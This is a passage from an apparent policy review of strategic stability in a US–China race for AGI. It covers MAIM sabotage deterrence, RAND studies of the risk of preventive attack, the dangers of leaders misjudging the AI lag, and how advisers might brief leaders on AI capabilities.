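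Threatening to sabotage the saboteur's own AI in return may not deter it either. Mueller cites a commentary on the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which argues that a state losing the race might happily sacrifice its own AI project to destroy its opponent's more advanced one, because it would lose less than its opponent.

MAIM also discourages states from protecting their AI too well, since the threat works only while each side can damage the other's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have suggested deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable to reassure rivals. Mueller doubts that this would be easy, because the infrastructure is large, has many backups and belongs mainly to private companies. He adds that a state can't both make its AI as safe as possible from attack and leave it exposed to reassure rivals.

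*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI industry harder to damage and to develop defences against AI-enabled attacks, whoever wins the race. If such defences halved the loss from a rival's dominance in the example above, the state would lose 15 by never attacking and 23 by attacking the project now, so it would no longer have a reason to attack, even with a lag near zero.

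Brundage would keep the threat of force for extreme cases but tie it to agreed safety and security rules, so that states would know how to avoid an attack. Such rules would take years to negotiate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine the race and finds that shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

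### How likely is a preventive attack?

In RAND's main study of the question, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined the pressures for preventive war in three scenarios. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

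One likely reason for the difference is that a state with AGI knows what it could lose, while a state trying to stop a rival must act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also believe its AI would help it win. These are judgements about political incentives, and no AGI monopoly has ever existed to test them against.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they may take superintelligence more seriously as AI improves. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a visible shift in power, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They also warn that an AI race could make war more likely in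 a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

China may also prefer to let the United States develop AGI first. Mueller suggests that it could steal or copy the results and then put them to better use. Attacking the American project would delay the technology that China hoped to copy. This plan depends on a reasonably long lag. If the first state with AGI could dominate its rivals within weeks, China would have little time to copy anything. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat might become desperate, as Japan's leaders did before they attacked the United States in 1941.

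### When leaders are wrong about the lag

Governments act on their estimate of the lag, which may be wrong, and Mueller considers their beliefs more important than the actual pace of AI. In the example above, suppose the lag is long but the rival thinks it is near zero. The rival attacks at an expected loss of 26, when waiting would have reduced the loss to 12. There is a 70% chance that it has started a conflict over a project that would never have let the leader dominate it.

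RAND has some evidence that beliefs of this kind affect the advice governments get. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be military, but bypassing those procedures could exclude the people most likely to ask whether the threat was real.

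The leading state can make the opposite mistake. If its AI finds thousands of flaws overnight, its leaders may think they can already disable the rival's forces and may make demands they cannot enforce. Rendall and colleagues share the earlier worry that secret cyber attacks could leave both sides too confident to back down. Fearon thinks the possibility of hidden intrusions might instead make leaders cautious, because they could never be sure their own systems would work.

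Overestimating the lag is dangerous too, because a state may put off precautions until it is too late. But precautions such as moving launchers more often or fixing a command network are much easier to reverse than an attack on a data centre.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a dilemma that RAND's work raises for people who advise governments. If leaders are more likely to start a war when they believe in powerful AI, explaining its potential to them may increase the danger. Advisers could instead say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives, but leaders would then have to learn about it during a crisis. Advisers could reduce the danger by explaining the whole lag as well as what the AI can do. A president told only that an AI can break into a company's network in 15 hours may think there is no time to lose, but would have less reason to hurry if also told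 that nobody has gained access to the rival's nuclear command system.
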